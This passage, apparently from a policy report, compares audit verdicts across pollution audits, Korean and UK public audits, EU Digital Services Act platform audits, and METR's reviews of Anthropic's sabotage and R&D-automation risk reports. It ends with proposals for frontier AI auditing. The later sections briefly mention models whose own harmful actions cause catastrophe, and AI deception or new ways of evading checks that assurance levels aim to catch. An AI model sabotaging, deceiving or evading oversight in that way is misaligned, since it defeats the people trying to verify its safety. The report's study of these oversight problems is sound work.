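1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
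4. In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors received about $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The paper's estimates imply the following results for all pollutants combined.

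| Readings within the legal limit | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditor | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| According to the repeat check | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Difference (percentage points) | 28.8 | 5.4 |

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant, and the new system cut that share by about 80%. The auditors did this by reporting values just below the limit. At plants under the old system, they put 73% of airborne particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit, but the colleges found only 19% in that range and 59% above the limit.

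In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. These firms reported more violations at the plants the researchers had assigned to them, so the new system did not simply attract more honest firms.

About six months after the last audit visits, plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be chance. Penalties probably explain this pattern. The regulator seldom threatened to close a plant or cut off its electricity for slightly exceeding a limit, but did so in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit. The size of the overall reduction is uncertain, because it falls to 0.11 standard deviations if the most extreme 1% of readings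 are capped.

The experiment tested all four parts together, so it does not show what a change in payment alone would achieve. Duflo and colleagues doubt that the parts would work well separately. If nobody checked the readings, a plant could bribe its assigned auditor. If plants chose their own auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in business, even with some checks.

Two nonrandomized comparisons within the experiment provide weaker evidence that checks and rewards for accuracy mattered a good deal. Reported pollution rose by 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began, a year after the central pool started paying the auditors. Auditors whose work the colleges had recently checked also reported more accurately at plants where the client still chose and paid them.

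The results apply only partly to company audits. A college can measure the same chimney again within days, but repeating a company's audit would be slow and expensive, so PCAOB inspectors review the auditor's working papers instead. US auditors also face lawsuits and regular inspections, so they probably have less room to improve than auditors who were selling reports for less than the work cost. Duflo and colleagues add that a financial auditor needs time to learn a client's books, so assignments might have to last longer than a year.

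### Laboratory markets

Laboratory experiments can change who hires the auditor while holding everything else constant. Mayhew and Pike (2004), in *Does investor selection of auditors enhance auditor independence?*, set up markets in which either managers or investors could hire and fire auditors. Mayhew and Pike could count violations of independence directly, which nobody can do with real audits. Auditors were more independent when investors chose them.

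This is good evidence that the power to hire can bias an auditor, but laboratory markets leave out much of what restrains real auditors, such as professional standards. A large company's shareholders also cannot easily act together to hire an auditor, so someone has to choose one for them. *Realigning Auditors' Accountability* (Hurley, Mayhew and Obermire, 2019) reports a newer experiment designed around this problem, which varied whether a manager or an independent third party hired the auditor and, separately, whether the auditor was told that the job was on investors' behalf. Having a regulator appoint auditors changes who hires them, but not necessarily whether they are told they are working for investors.

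*Does regulator designation of auditors improve independence?* used a survey of 81 practising auditors in eastern China to test appointment by a regulator, and found that it made them more independent. However, the auditors had no real client to lose.

### South Korea's designated auditors

South Korea has tried several ways of choosing company auditors. Until 1984 the accountants' professional body assigned them, and critics thought this gave auditors no reason to do good work. Companies then chose their own auditors freely, and critics blamed competition between auditors for poor audits. In 1991 the financial regulator began to designate auditors for some companies, including those with heavy debts, those that had changed auditors for unacceptable reasons and those whose accounts had failed a review.

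Bae, Kallapur and Rho (2013) studied this system in *Does Regulator Selection of Auditors Improve Audit Quality?*, using data from 1993 to 2008. They found no significant increase in negative opinions under designated auditors. Designated auditors also spent fewer hours on their audits, and their clients had larger discretionary accruals, the parts of reported profit that depend on managers' estimates and can be a sign of manipulation.

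Kim and Yi (2009) had earlier found smaller discretionary accruals at companies with designated auditors than at companies that had never had one. Bae and colleagues reproduced that result, but it changed when they added the years in which the designated companies had chosen their own auditors. They concluded that Kim and Yi had mostly measured differences between the two groups of companies.

The result for accruals in Bae and colleagues' comparison is hard to interpret because companies entered designation when they were in trouble, and trouble could make their accounts look worse even if the new auditor was stricter. The result for opinions is more informative, since troubled companies should have received more negative opinions even without a stricter auditor.

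Designation also left auditors with a reason to please the client, because it usually lasted only one or two years and 53% of companies kept the designated auditor when they were free to choose again. The study is therefore a poor test of ending the client's control, though it is a fair test of briefly interrupting it. Bae and colleagues got similar results for designations of more than three years, when the regulator had to replace the auditor, but an auditor could not be sure at the start that a designation would last that long.

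Korea extended auditor designation after auditors missed a 5.7 trillion won fraud at Daewoo Shipbuilding. According to Asia Economy's *"Excessive Corporate Burden"... Auditor Designation System Undergoes Overhaul After 4 Years*, listed and other large companies that have chosen their own auditor for six years must now accept a designated one for the next three. The companies still pay for the audit, and many complain that fees have risen sharply.

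Asia Economy's *71 Listed Companies Received 'Adverse Opinions' on Audit Reports Last Year* reports the regulator's counts for fiscal 2020, when designated auditors gave clean opinions to 92.8% of listed companies and freely chosen auditors to 99.0%. Designated auditors were therefore about seven times as likely to give an opinion that was not clean. The regulator attributed the gap to the poor finances of many designated companies, so it may not be an effect of designation.

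Later figures support that explanation. Asia Economy's *53 Listed Companies Received 'Adverse Opinions' in Audit Reports Last Year* reports that the gap had shrunk from 6.2 percentage points to 2.6 by fiscal 2022, which the regulator attributed to the growing number of ordinary companies whose turn for designation had come. This change in mix could lower the overall rate of negative opinions without any auditor becoming more lenient. If designated auditors gave negative opinions to 10% of troubled companies and 1% of ordinary ones, the overall rate would fall from 7.75% to 3.25% when the troubled companies' share of designations fell from three-quarters to one-quarter.

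Negative opinions also became more common across the whole market, rising from 0.6% of listed companies in fiscal 2015 to 2.8% in 2019, according to Park's *65 Listed Companies Last Year Received 'Adverse' Audit Opinions*. The regulator attributed the increase to a stricter audit law, but the rate had been rising before the law took effect. Despite the headline, none of the 65 opinions in 2019 was an adverse opinion; 58 were disclaimers and seven were qualified opinions. Sixty-two cited scope limitations, and only one cited a violation of accounting rules. The rate has since fallen to 2.4% for fiscal 2025, according to Samil PwC's *GAAS* (2026).

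Even freely chosen Korean auditors gave negative opinions to 1% of listed companies in fiscal 2020, about 25 times the 0.04% rate in the US study that Treasury & Risk reported. Clients chose the auditors in both groups, so client selection cannot explain the difference. The SEC's refusal to accept such opinions may explain part of it. But Korean companies also have a strong reason to avoid a disclaimer, which can lead to delisting. In April 2026, 54 listed companies faced that risk, mainly because of their audit opinions, according to Asia Economy's *Fifty-Four Listed Companies Face Delisting Risk Due to Insufficient Auditor Opinions*.

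The threat sometimes leads companies to correct their accounts. Asia Economy's *Increase in Amendments to Audit Reports of Listed Companies Last Year* reports that 18 companies did so in one year after a negative opinion, then submitted the accounts for a new audit and received a clean opinion, up from seven the year before. In the United States, most such corrections would happen before publication.

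### The US government's accounts

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits the US government's combined accounts. It works for Congress, and the departments it audits cannot replace it or cut its fee. It has disclaimed an opinion every year since its first audit, for fiscal 1997, and the U.S. Treasury's *Management's Discussion and Analysis* acknowledges the latest disclaimer, for fiscal 2025.

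GAO's *Financial Audit* (2026) gives three main reasons:

- the Department of Defense has serious problems in managing its finances;
- federal agencies cannot properly account for transactions with one another;
- the process for preparing the combined accounts is weak.

According to GAO's *U.S. Government's 2025 and 2024 Consolidated Financial Statements*, agencies with a disclaimer, a qualified opinion or unaudited figures account for about $1.4 trillion of the government's $7.3 trillion net cost, or about 19%.

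GAO reports progress and uses its disclaimers to tell Congress where the problems are, but nearly three decades of disclaimers have not been enough to fix the accounts. A company in this position could lose its stock market listing, while the government can keep taxing and borrowing. The title of NJCPA's *Financial Report of the U.S. Government: One of the Best-Kept Secrets* (2026), an article from New Jersey's accountants' society, suggests that the report receives little attention.

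GAO's record shows that an auditor the client cannot dismiss will keep reporting bad news year after year. It is weak evidence about the effect of who pays the auditor, because no client-paid firm audits the same accounts. A private auditor might well disclaim an opinion on them too, since so much evidence is missing and the gaps are well known.

### Disclaimers on English councils

Most English councils pay for their audits, but a body called Public Sector Audit Appointments (PSAA) selects the accounting firms on their behalf. By the early 2020s, these audits were years behind. Auditors delivered 57.5% of opinions for 2018/19 by the original publication date, but only 1.1% of those for 2022/23.

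The UK government responded by setting a series of "backstop" dates by which councils had to publish their accounts with an audit opinion. Auditors who had not finished by then would have to qualify or disclaim their opinion. The government correctly predicted in a policy paper that the first deadline, in December 2024, would produce hundreds of disclaimers. The figures below come from PSAA's *Local government audit opinion data* (2024) and its 2026 update, and show the position at the deadline for each year's accounts.

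| Accounts for | Disclaimed because of the deadline | Opinion still outstanding |
|---|---|---|
| 2018/19 | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| 2019/20 | 2.1% | 1.7% |
| 2020/21 | 7.0% | 3.4% |
| 2021/22 | 23.6% | 4.7% |
| 2022/23 | 43.9% | 6.4% |
| 2023/24 | 47.3% | 10.5% |
| 2024/25 | 41.1% | 7.9% |

Readers can infer almost nothing about a particular council's honesty or competence from these disclaimers. For 2024/25, auditors attributed 231 disclaimers and qualified opinions to the deadline and seven, including two disclaimers, to other causes. A resident whose council received a disclaimer would have to read the auditor's reasons to learn whether the council had a problem of its own or the auditor had run out of time.

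The deadlines got accounts published sooner. EY's *From reset to recovery* concludes that they largely cleared the backlog, but "at the cost of assurance". Restoring assurance is slow because each year's accounts start from the previous year's closing balances. If nobody has audited those balances, the next auditor must do the missing work or limit the new opinion.

Some councils are recovering. For 2024/25, 9% of published opinions moved from a disclaimer to a qualified opinion, and almost 3% moved to a clean one, according to a ministerial statement in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 26th March 2026* (2026). A qualified opinion means the auditor can vouch for most of the accounts, according to *More local government bodies receive disclaimed audit opinions*, published by ICAEW, a professional body for accountants. The number of deadline disclaimers fell from 217 at the 2023/24 deadline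 to 188 for 2024/25, with 36 opinions for 2024/25 still to come. The ICAEW article overstates this progress by giving the earlier number as 243, which includes opinions that arrived after the 2023/24 deadline.

The government had hoped most deadline disclaimers would end with the 2024/25 accounts. It now aims to clear them by the end of 2027/28, according to the *Ministerial letter to local bodies* from MHCLG, the ministry responsible for councils. The ministry blames a shortage of auditors, among other things, and says some councils' accounts contained significant errors or lacked evidence.

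The gaps in council audits also affect the national accounts. The National Audit Office, which audits the UK central government, again declined to give an opinion on the combined public sector accounts for 2024/25. The Accountant's *NAO again declines to sign off WGA over council audit gaps* reports that 280 submissions from English local authorities were unaudited or had received a disclaimer.

The UK government's *Local audit reform* describes a new Local Audit Office that will appoint councils' auditors and oversee their work under a law that came into force in April 2026. This may improve coordination, but an outside body already chose most councils' auditors when the backlog built up. The new office will also need enough auditors to do the work.

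## Verdicts in published audits of online platforms and AI companies

Auditors of large online platforms in the European Union usually give negative opinions, even though the platforms choose and pay them. The Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law, gives these auditors a fixed set of verdicts. Outside reviewers of AI companies' safety claims have also begun to publish criticism, but they have no agreed set of verdicts.

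### How the DSA audits work

The strictest parts of the DSA apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about 10% of its population. These companies must assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their services, such as the spread of illegal content and harm to children. They must also hire an independent auditor at least once a year to check whether they have met this duty and many narrower ones. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, enforces the rules and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026).

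The platform commissions and pays for the audit. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) describes the safeguards: the fee may not depend on the result, the auditor may not have sold the platform non-audit services in the previous 12 months, and no firm may audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. According to the European Ombudsman, the platform must publish the report within three months of receiving it. It may leave out confidential information.

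These audits will soon cover ChatGPT, which the Commission designated as a very large search engine in August 2026. Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act* gives the end of December 2026 as the deadline for compliance. The auditor then has a year to complete the first report.

### How single findings become one verdict

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets out the grades. For each obligation, the auditor concludes that the platform complied ("positive"), complied but could improve ("positive with comments") or did not comply ("negative"). The overall opinion follows from these conclusions:

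- it is positive if every conclusion is positive;
- it is positive with comments if at least one conclusion has comments and none is negative;
- it is negative if at least one conclusion is negative.

DSA audits have no middle grade like the qualified opinion. The auditor judges what is material for each obligation, but failing a single obligation makes the overall verdict negative, just as a single material weakness makes a US opinion on internal control adverse.

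A platform can therefore get a negative opinion very easily. Google (2024) lists about 65 obligations in YouTube's first audit report. If a platform had an independent 6% chance of failing each one, it would have only about a 2% chance of avoiding a negative opinion. A platform that failed one obligation would receive the same overall opinion as a platform that failed all 65.

The regulation has no separate grade for missing evidence. An auditor who cannot reach a conclusion with reasonable assurance must explain why in the report, and many auditors call this a disclaimer. The regulation does not make clear how a missing conclusion affects the overall opinion. The overall opinion cannot be "positive", because that requires a positive conclusion on every obligation. But the regulation's literal wording would allow "positive with comments" however many conclusions were missing, as long as at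 least one conclusion was "positive with comments" and none was negative. The auditor could also decline to give an overall opinion.

Platforms strongly influence the standard they must meet, because auditors base their criteria on the benchmarks each platform uses to monitor its own compliance. An auditor who considers a benchmark too weak, but finds that the platform met it, gives a verdict of "positive with comments". According to Deloitte's *Internet Regulation Updater*, many auditors and platforms had asked for criteria based on the platforms' benchmarks. Companies cannot choose their own benchmarks for their financial statements, because GAAP is the same for everyone.

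### The verdicts so far

Platforms published the first round of audit reports in late 2024 and the second in late 2025. The counts below come from KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026), and those for 2024 are calculated from its percentages. KPMG audits some of the platforms.

| Overall opinion | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | 16 | 19 |
| Positive with comments | 1 | 1 (Snapchat) |
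| Positive | 0 | 1 (Stripchat) |
| No overall opinion | 2 | 2 (Facebook and Instagram) |
| Total | 19 | 23 |

Auditors gave negative opinions in 35 of 42 reports, or 83%. For the two favorable verdicts in 2025, neither auditor stated an overall opinion, and KPMG inferred each verdict from the individual conclusions.

Auditors have not always followed the formula. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* reports that the 18 platforms other than Wikipedia each had at least one negative conclusion in 2024. All 18 should therefore have received a negative overall opinion, but only 16 did. In 2025 the auditor of X, formerly Twitter, gave a negative overall opinion because the Commission was investigating so many of X's obligations, although KPMG found no negative conclusion on any single one. The auditor of Facebook and Instagram faced the same problem and gave no overall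 opinion.

The individual conclusions are much more favorable than the overall opinions.

| Conclusions on single obligations | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

In 2025 platforms most often failed in their duty to promptly tell people who report illegal content what the platform decided and how to challenge the decision. Auditors reached a negative conclusion on this duty in 43% of the audit reports. They can fairly easily establish such a failure from a sample of notices, and a platform can usually fix it.

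The fall in negative conclusions may overstate the improvement. The percentages exclude obligations on which auditors reached no conclusion, so a platform's results can improve when an auditor reaches no conclusion instead of a negative one. The second round also included four new platforms. KPMG itself saw little evidence so far that platforms' fixes to how they handle illegal content would last.

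Some auditors have reintroduced a middle grade for individual obligations. The legend in YouTube's 2024 report labels some obligations "Partial compliance (negative – except for)", borrowing the wording of a qualified opinion. Google Play's report (Google, 2025) uses the same label, along with separate grades for obligations the service did not comply with and for partial failures it had since corrected. These grades are more informative than "negative" alone, but they don't affect the overall opinion.

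### Differences between auditors

Albert (2025) reports in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* that three accounting firms carried out 17 of the 19 audits in the first round. Zornetta counts nine audits by EY, but Zornetta's list of the firms' clients and Albert's total imply that EY did ten.

| Auditor | Platforms, first round | Reports with a negative conclusion | Reports with a negative conclusion on systemic risks |
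|---|---|---|---|
| EY | Apple's App Store, Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Snapchat and five Google services | 10 of 10 | 0 |
| Deloitte | Bing, Booking.com, LinkedIn, Zalando | 4 of 4 | 0 |
| KPMG | AliExpress, Amazon, TikTok | 3 of 3 | 0 |
| FTI Consulting | X | 1 of 1 | 1 |
| Holistic AI | Wikipedia | 0 of 1 | 0 |

The last column shows that all three large firms reported failures on some of the DSA's narrower duties, but none gave a negative conclusion on whether a platform had properly assessed and reduced its systemic risks, which is the most important duty and the hardest to define. Albert found that these firms mostly checked whether the platform had a documented process, and that their recommendations were vague.

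Fees are one possible reason for this caution. Another is that nobody had yet established what an adequate assessment of risks to elections, for example, looks like, so an auditor would have had little basis for calling one inadequate. Auditors did become slightly stricter in 2025, when between 5% and 9% of the conclusions on the main systemic-risk duties, or one or two platforms, were negative.

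For four platforms in the first round (AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok), auditors disclaimed a conclusion on systemic risks because the Commission was already investigating. The European Contact Group, an industry body whose members include EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO, had advised auditors to do this in many cases because, it said, the Commission might hold important evidence the auditor had not seen. Albert thinks the auditors were also worried about liability if the Commission later contradicted them. The legal scholar Daniel Holznagel doubts that the law allows such disclaimers.

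The argument about unseen evidence is weak by the standards of financial auditing, where a pending lawsuit does not normally prevent an opinion. A DSA auditor could likewise judge the available evidence and state that the Commission might reach a different conclusion. Disclaiming a conclusion also withholds the auditor's judgment where the public has most reason to want it. For example, KPMG disclaimed a conclusion on AliExpress's systemic risks, and the Commission has since fined AliExpress €550 million in connection with illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products.

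### What followed the negative opinions

After a negative opinion, the auditor has to recommend improvements, and the platform publishes a report on how it will carry them out or why it refuses. A negative opinion does not trigger a penalty. The Commission may use the audit as evidence, but it bases its decisions on its own findings.

X refused. FTI had found that X had not properly examined how its recommendation algorithms, content moderation, advertising and use of data contributed to systemic risks. X had also told FTI that a separate assessment of data-related risks existed, but did not provide it. In its reply, X argued that the rules were unclear, that the Commission was still investigating, and that the Commission might eventually disagree with FTI.

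X then replaced FTI with BDO. Because BDO belonged to the European Contact Group, X could expect it to withhold conclusions on matters under investigation, and BDO did. This looks like opinion shopping, although X was free to change auditors and its motive is not on record. BDO's overall opinion was still negative, but X no longer had negative conclusions on its systemic risks. X also had no recommendations to answer where BDO withheld a conclusion, because under the regulation auditors attach recommendations only to conclusions that are negative or positive with comments.

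FTI was less strict about data access. Zornetta notes that FTI found X compliant with the duty to give researchers access to public data, although the Commission had accused X of breaching it.

In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaching transparency rules. In July 2026 it approved X's compliance plan, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026). The US government has said it will join the effort to overturn the fine, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*. When the Commission imposed the fine, it had not yet decided whether X had neglected its systemic risks, so the case neither confirms nor refutes FTI's most serious findings.

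Of the 18 platforms that received a negative conclusion in 2024, only X and AliExpress (11%) had changed auditors by the second round. Wikipedia's auditor reached no negative conclusions in 2024, but in 2025 its share of negative conclusions was higher than that of any other platform's auditor. Some third-round reports had not appeared by the start of December 2026, but Pornhub's had. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, found that FTI had rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. Pornhub again refused to verify the age of all its users, and FTI rejected its argument that doing so would threaten adults' privacy and push people to less safe sites.

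### Why platforms get more negative opinions than companies do

Clients choose and pay the auditors in both DSA audits and financial audits, but DSA auditors gave negative opinions in 83% of reports, while auditors of US public companies gave qualified opinions, adverse opinions or disclaimers in 0.04% of the reports in the study that Treasury & Risk described.

This does not show that DSA auditors are more independent than financial auditors. The SEC would normally reject a negative opinion on a company's accounts, but a platform can publish a negative DSA opinion and keep operating. Many other platforms receive negative opinions too, so there is little stigma. A DSA auditor also reports on the whole past year, so a platform cannot undo a failure to send users notices months ago in the way that a company can correct a wrong figure before publishing its accounts.

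The formula also widens the gap. If one uncorrected error in any of 65 figures required an adverse opinion on a company's accounts, there would be many more adverse opinions. The DSA figures show that client-paid auditors readily publish negative verdicts when the rules leave them little choice and the client loses little. They are less useful for predicting what auditors will do when a negative verdict requires a difficult judgment and could seriously harm the client.

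### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models and reviews developers' claims about their safety. In May 2026 it published a review of one section of a risk report by Anthropic, the developer of Claude. In that section Anthropic argued there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field.

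METR agreed that the risk was very low but thought "the evidence presented in the report is inadequate to establish this". Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about the use of its model. METR objected that the sample was too small and that the questions were poorly framed and not detailed enough. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR also thought Anthropic's argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it.

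METR agreed with the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence.

None of the usual audit grades describes this verdict well.

| Grade | What it would convey correctly | How it would mislead |
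|---|---|---|
| Unqualified | METR accepts the conclusion | It would hide the inadequate evidence |
| Qualified | METR has specific objections | It would suggest that the rest of the argument is sufficient |
| Adverse | The report does not support its conclusion | Readers might think the risk is high |
| Disclaimer | The report contains too little evidence | METR did reach a conclusion, using other evidence |

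The difficulty is that a risk report contains both a conclusion and an argument for it, and METR judged them separately. Company accounts consist mostly of conclusions. Suppose the furniture chain values its stock at $120 million after a careless count of a few shops, and the auditor counts everything and also gets $120 million. The auditor can give a clean opinion on the accounts because the figure is right, though the careless count could lead to an adverse opinion on internal control.

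That pair of opinions is the closest match to METR's review. BDO gave Super Micro the same pair in 2025. The match is still only approximate, because an opinion on internal control concerns a company's procedures in general, whereas METR criticised one particular argument.

The two halves of the verdict matter to different readers. Someone deciding in May 2026 whether to worry about Opus 4.6 mainly needed to know that METR considered the risk very low. The verdict on the evidence mattered more to a reader asking whether Anthropic had made an adequate case in February, since the later tests and months of public use could not have informed a decision to release the model. A single grade would have left out what one of these readers needed.

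METR published two versions of the review. One covers Anthropic's report as METR first received it, and the other covers changes that METR expected Anthropic to make. METR recommends the original version. Readers can see both the miscounted survey answer and that METR had to point it out, whereas investors can't see such errors when a company corrects its accounts before publication.

### METR's earlier reviews

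METR had already reviewed two Anthropic reports on "sabotage risk", the risk that a model's own harmful actions contribute to a catastrophe. All three reviews give a favorable verdict on the report's conclusion, but they differ on how well the report supports it.

| Review | Verdict on the conclusion | Verdict on the support | Nearest DSA grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Agrees that the risk is low | Evidence reasonably complete and reasoning mostly clear, with some possible overconfidence | Positive with comments |
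| March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 | Agrees that the risk is very low but not negligible | Evidence generally clear, but several subclaims weak without more work | Positive with comments, though the comments are serious |
| May 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 | Agrees that the risk is very low | Inadequate | None |

The DSA grades in the last column are a rough translation, and METR does not use them. Both earlier reviews fall under "positive with comments", although the criticism in March was clearly stronger. In the March review, METR said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

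The reviews also differ in how much readers can learn about corrections. In October 2025, METR disclosed that Anthropic's report and METR's own review had both gone through several revisions, but its verdict applied only to the finished report. In both March and May, METR published separate reviews of the original and revised versions, with an appendix on the differences.

METR does not disclose in its summaries whether anyone paid for these reviews, so the reviews are not evidence about client payment. They also do not show whether METR would publish a disagreement with a company's main conclusion, because it had none to report. A company with a weak case might not ask for a review.

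### Redactions and control over publication

METR dealt with hidden information more formally in its *Frontier Risk Report*, which examined the risks of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and a wide range of confidential information. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one on the industry.

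METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) opens with a "redaction summary statement". In it, METR states that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, "there was no additional redacted information that was important to our conclusions". METR calls a statement with exceptions "qualified", the term auditors use. In October 2025, it made a similar but less standardized judgment, finding Anthropic's redactions justified on balance and accurately marked.

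The statement works somewhat like an auditor's disclosure of a scope limitation, because readers learn from it whether a gap affects the conclusions. But unlike an auditor facing a scope limitation, METR had seen the missing material. Readers have to trust METR's judgment of what was important, which METR acknowledges was subjective. The companies had some interesting supporting details removed, and METR did not qualify the statement because of those removals.

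The companies had no right to approve the public report, although some of METR's earlier agreements had required it to submit certain evaluation reports for approval. The companies could still decide which of their confidential information METR published. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor changes in response to their comments.

A company could also have left METR's project without public notice before it approved the use of its confidential information, so readers would not know if another AI company had joined and withdrawn. By contrast, investors learn from Form 8-K when a US public company loses its auditor.

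METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies, and it states that this affected the option to leave silently and how hard it resisted redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, but it stands by its conclusions.

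## Arguments for and against a standard form of dissent in AI evaluation

Organisations that test AI models for the companies that build them usually state their conclusions in their own words. They could instead adopt fixed grades like those of financial auditors, including grades for disagreeing with the company and for being unable to judge. The argument for doing so has two premises:

- Fixed grades lead readers to expect some dissent, make reports comparable and make a negative verdict hard to soften.
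- Evaluators who depend on AI companies have the same conflict of interest as auditors who depend on their clients.

The argument for a standard form of dissent holds only if fixed grades also make it easier for an evaluator paid by the client to dissent. The record of financial auditing only partly supports that.

### Whether fixed grades produce dissent

Fixed wording is not enough to make auditors dissent. US auditors almost never give a negative opinion on a company's accounts, while auditors of online platforms in the EU usually do give a negative opinion. Dissent depends more on how much a negative opinion would harm the client and how much discretion the auditor has than on the wording.

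Even a rarely used grade can be useful, because it forces the evaluator to take a position. Without grades, an evaluator with serious doubts can list the test results, add caveats and leave readers to draw their own conclusions. Grades make the evaluator either publish those doubts or write "agree" and answer for it if the model later does harm.

Grades also let people check the evaluators. If two evaluators grade the same 50 claims and match on 35, they agree 70% of the time, and the other 15 claims show where the criteria are vague. To count agreement between two narrative reports, someone would first have to translate them into grades.

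One objection is that grades give evaluators too much discretion. NTIA, a US government agency, reports a commenter's view that if AI auditors can be liable for false assurance, as financial auditors are, their audits should be as close as possible to a yes-or-no question. A yes-or-no answer is easier to defend in court, but an evaluator who has a moderate concern must then either alarm the public or say nothing. Financial auditors are in much the same position because the SEC doesn't accept qualified opinions.

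Another objection is that a single grade can mislead. In its May 2026 review, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion but found the company's evidence inadequate, and no audit grade covers that combination. Evaluators can solve this by giving two verdicts, one on the company's claim and one on its evidence.

### Whether AI evaluators have the auditor's conflict

AI companies pay some of their evaluators. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) states that the company offers all its outside assessors compensation, in cash or as free use of its models, and never makes payment depend on the results. Some assessors decline the compensation. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests whether models could help someone cause a biological disaster, asks some companies to cover its costs, takes no money for other assessments, and discloses which arrangement applies.

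The most detailed proposal for auditing AI companies is *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). It reports that evaluators are generally funded by a mixture of philanthropy and company payments, so many probably depend less on fees than accounting firms do.

But evaluators also depend on the companies for access. An evaluator that displeases a developer may not get to test that developer's next model before release, whether or not it takes the developer's money. US public companies must hire an auditor, whereas most AI developers can choose not to hire an evaluator. Miles Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI, told Fortune that companies "kind of write their own rules" for outside testing, The Decoder reports.

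AI evaluators also have very few possible clients. Ethical rules for accountants typically treat a client as a possible threat to independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. If all clients pay the same, a firm needs at least seven to keep each below 15%, and eleven to keep each below 10%. An evaluator that tests only frontier models would struggle to find that many, and Brundage and colleagues suggest that the limit for AI may have to be higher.

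The premise about conflicts of interest is therefore sound, although dependence on access may matter more than dependence on fees. Grades do not remove either kind of dependence.

### Proposals to change who pays

Brundage and colleagues list several possible sources of money for audits: insurers, a pool run by a regulator, businesses that use AI in high-stakes work, and a levy on the industry. They do not recommend one because there is little evidence on how well each works, but they wanted to see progress by the end of 2026. For their two most demanding kinds of audit, they would not let the audited company pay the auditor directly.

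They think insurers are promising because an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk. But that incentive stops at the policy's payout limit. An insurer whose policy pays at most $1 billion loses the same amount in a $1 billion accident as in a $100 billion one, so it has little reason to pay for a careful study of the worst disasters.

Tech Policy Press published a proposal for frontier AI companies to pool their money in an "AI Assessment Fund". The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would bring together the founding members and provide the first capital. With a pool, no single company could punish an evaluator by withholding a fee. But if the companies also ran the pool, they would share an interest in choosing lenient evaluators, and a company could still refuse an evaluator access. The Gujarat experiment combined pooled payment with random assignment and repeat checks.

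Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that a basic audit lasting several weeks to a few months would cost $300,000 to $600,000, and a more thorough one would cost $1 million or more. Ten thorough audits a year would therefore cost at least $10 million, a small fraction of the PCAOB's budget.

### What current proposals ask evaluators to report

Brundage and colleagues want each audit report to cover its scope, any exclusions and the reasons for them, the auditor's conclusions and reasoning, and recommendations. The auditor should also state "any reservations", but the proposal doesn't grade them by severity, so a reservation could be anything from a quibble to a reason to reject the company's whole case.

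They do propose four "AI Assurance Levels", which are easy to mistake for verdicts.

| Level | Typical audit | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months, testing one system mostly from outside | Any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Several months, with internal documents and staff interviews | Sophisticated fraud and problems in areas nobody sampled |
| 3, high | Several years, with full access to models and continuous monitoring | Extremely sophisticated deception |
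| 4, very high | Continuous checks designed to catch active deception | Entirely new ways of evading the checks |

A level shows how confident the auditor is in a conclusion, so an auditor could be highly confident that a company's safeguards are very poor. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 for the leading companies in the near term. In January 2026, they considered levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible.

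The proposal also includes an overseer modelled on the PCAOB. It would be a nonprofit that accredits auditors, inspects their work and can revoke their accreditation, with a government giving final approval to its standards. It could inspect an audit by having a second auditor repeat it with the same access. This should be easier than repeating a financial audit, since many model tests are automated. Several of the people behind the proposal work for organisations that might carry out such audits, so they have an interest in the field's growth, though they also propose strict limits on auditors.

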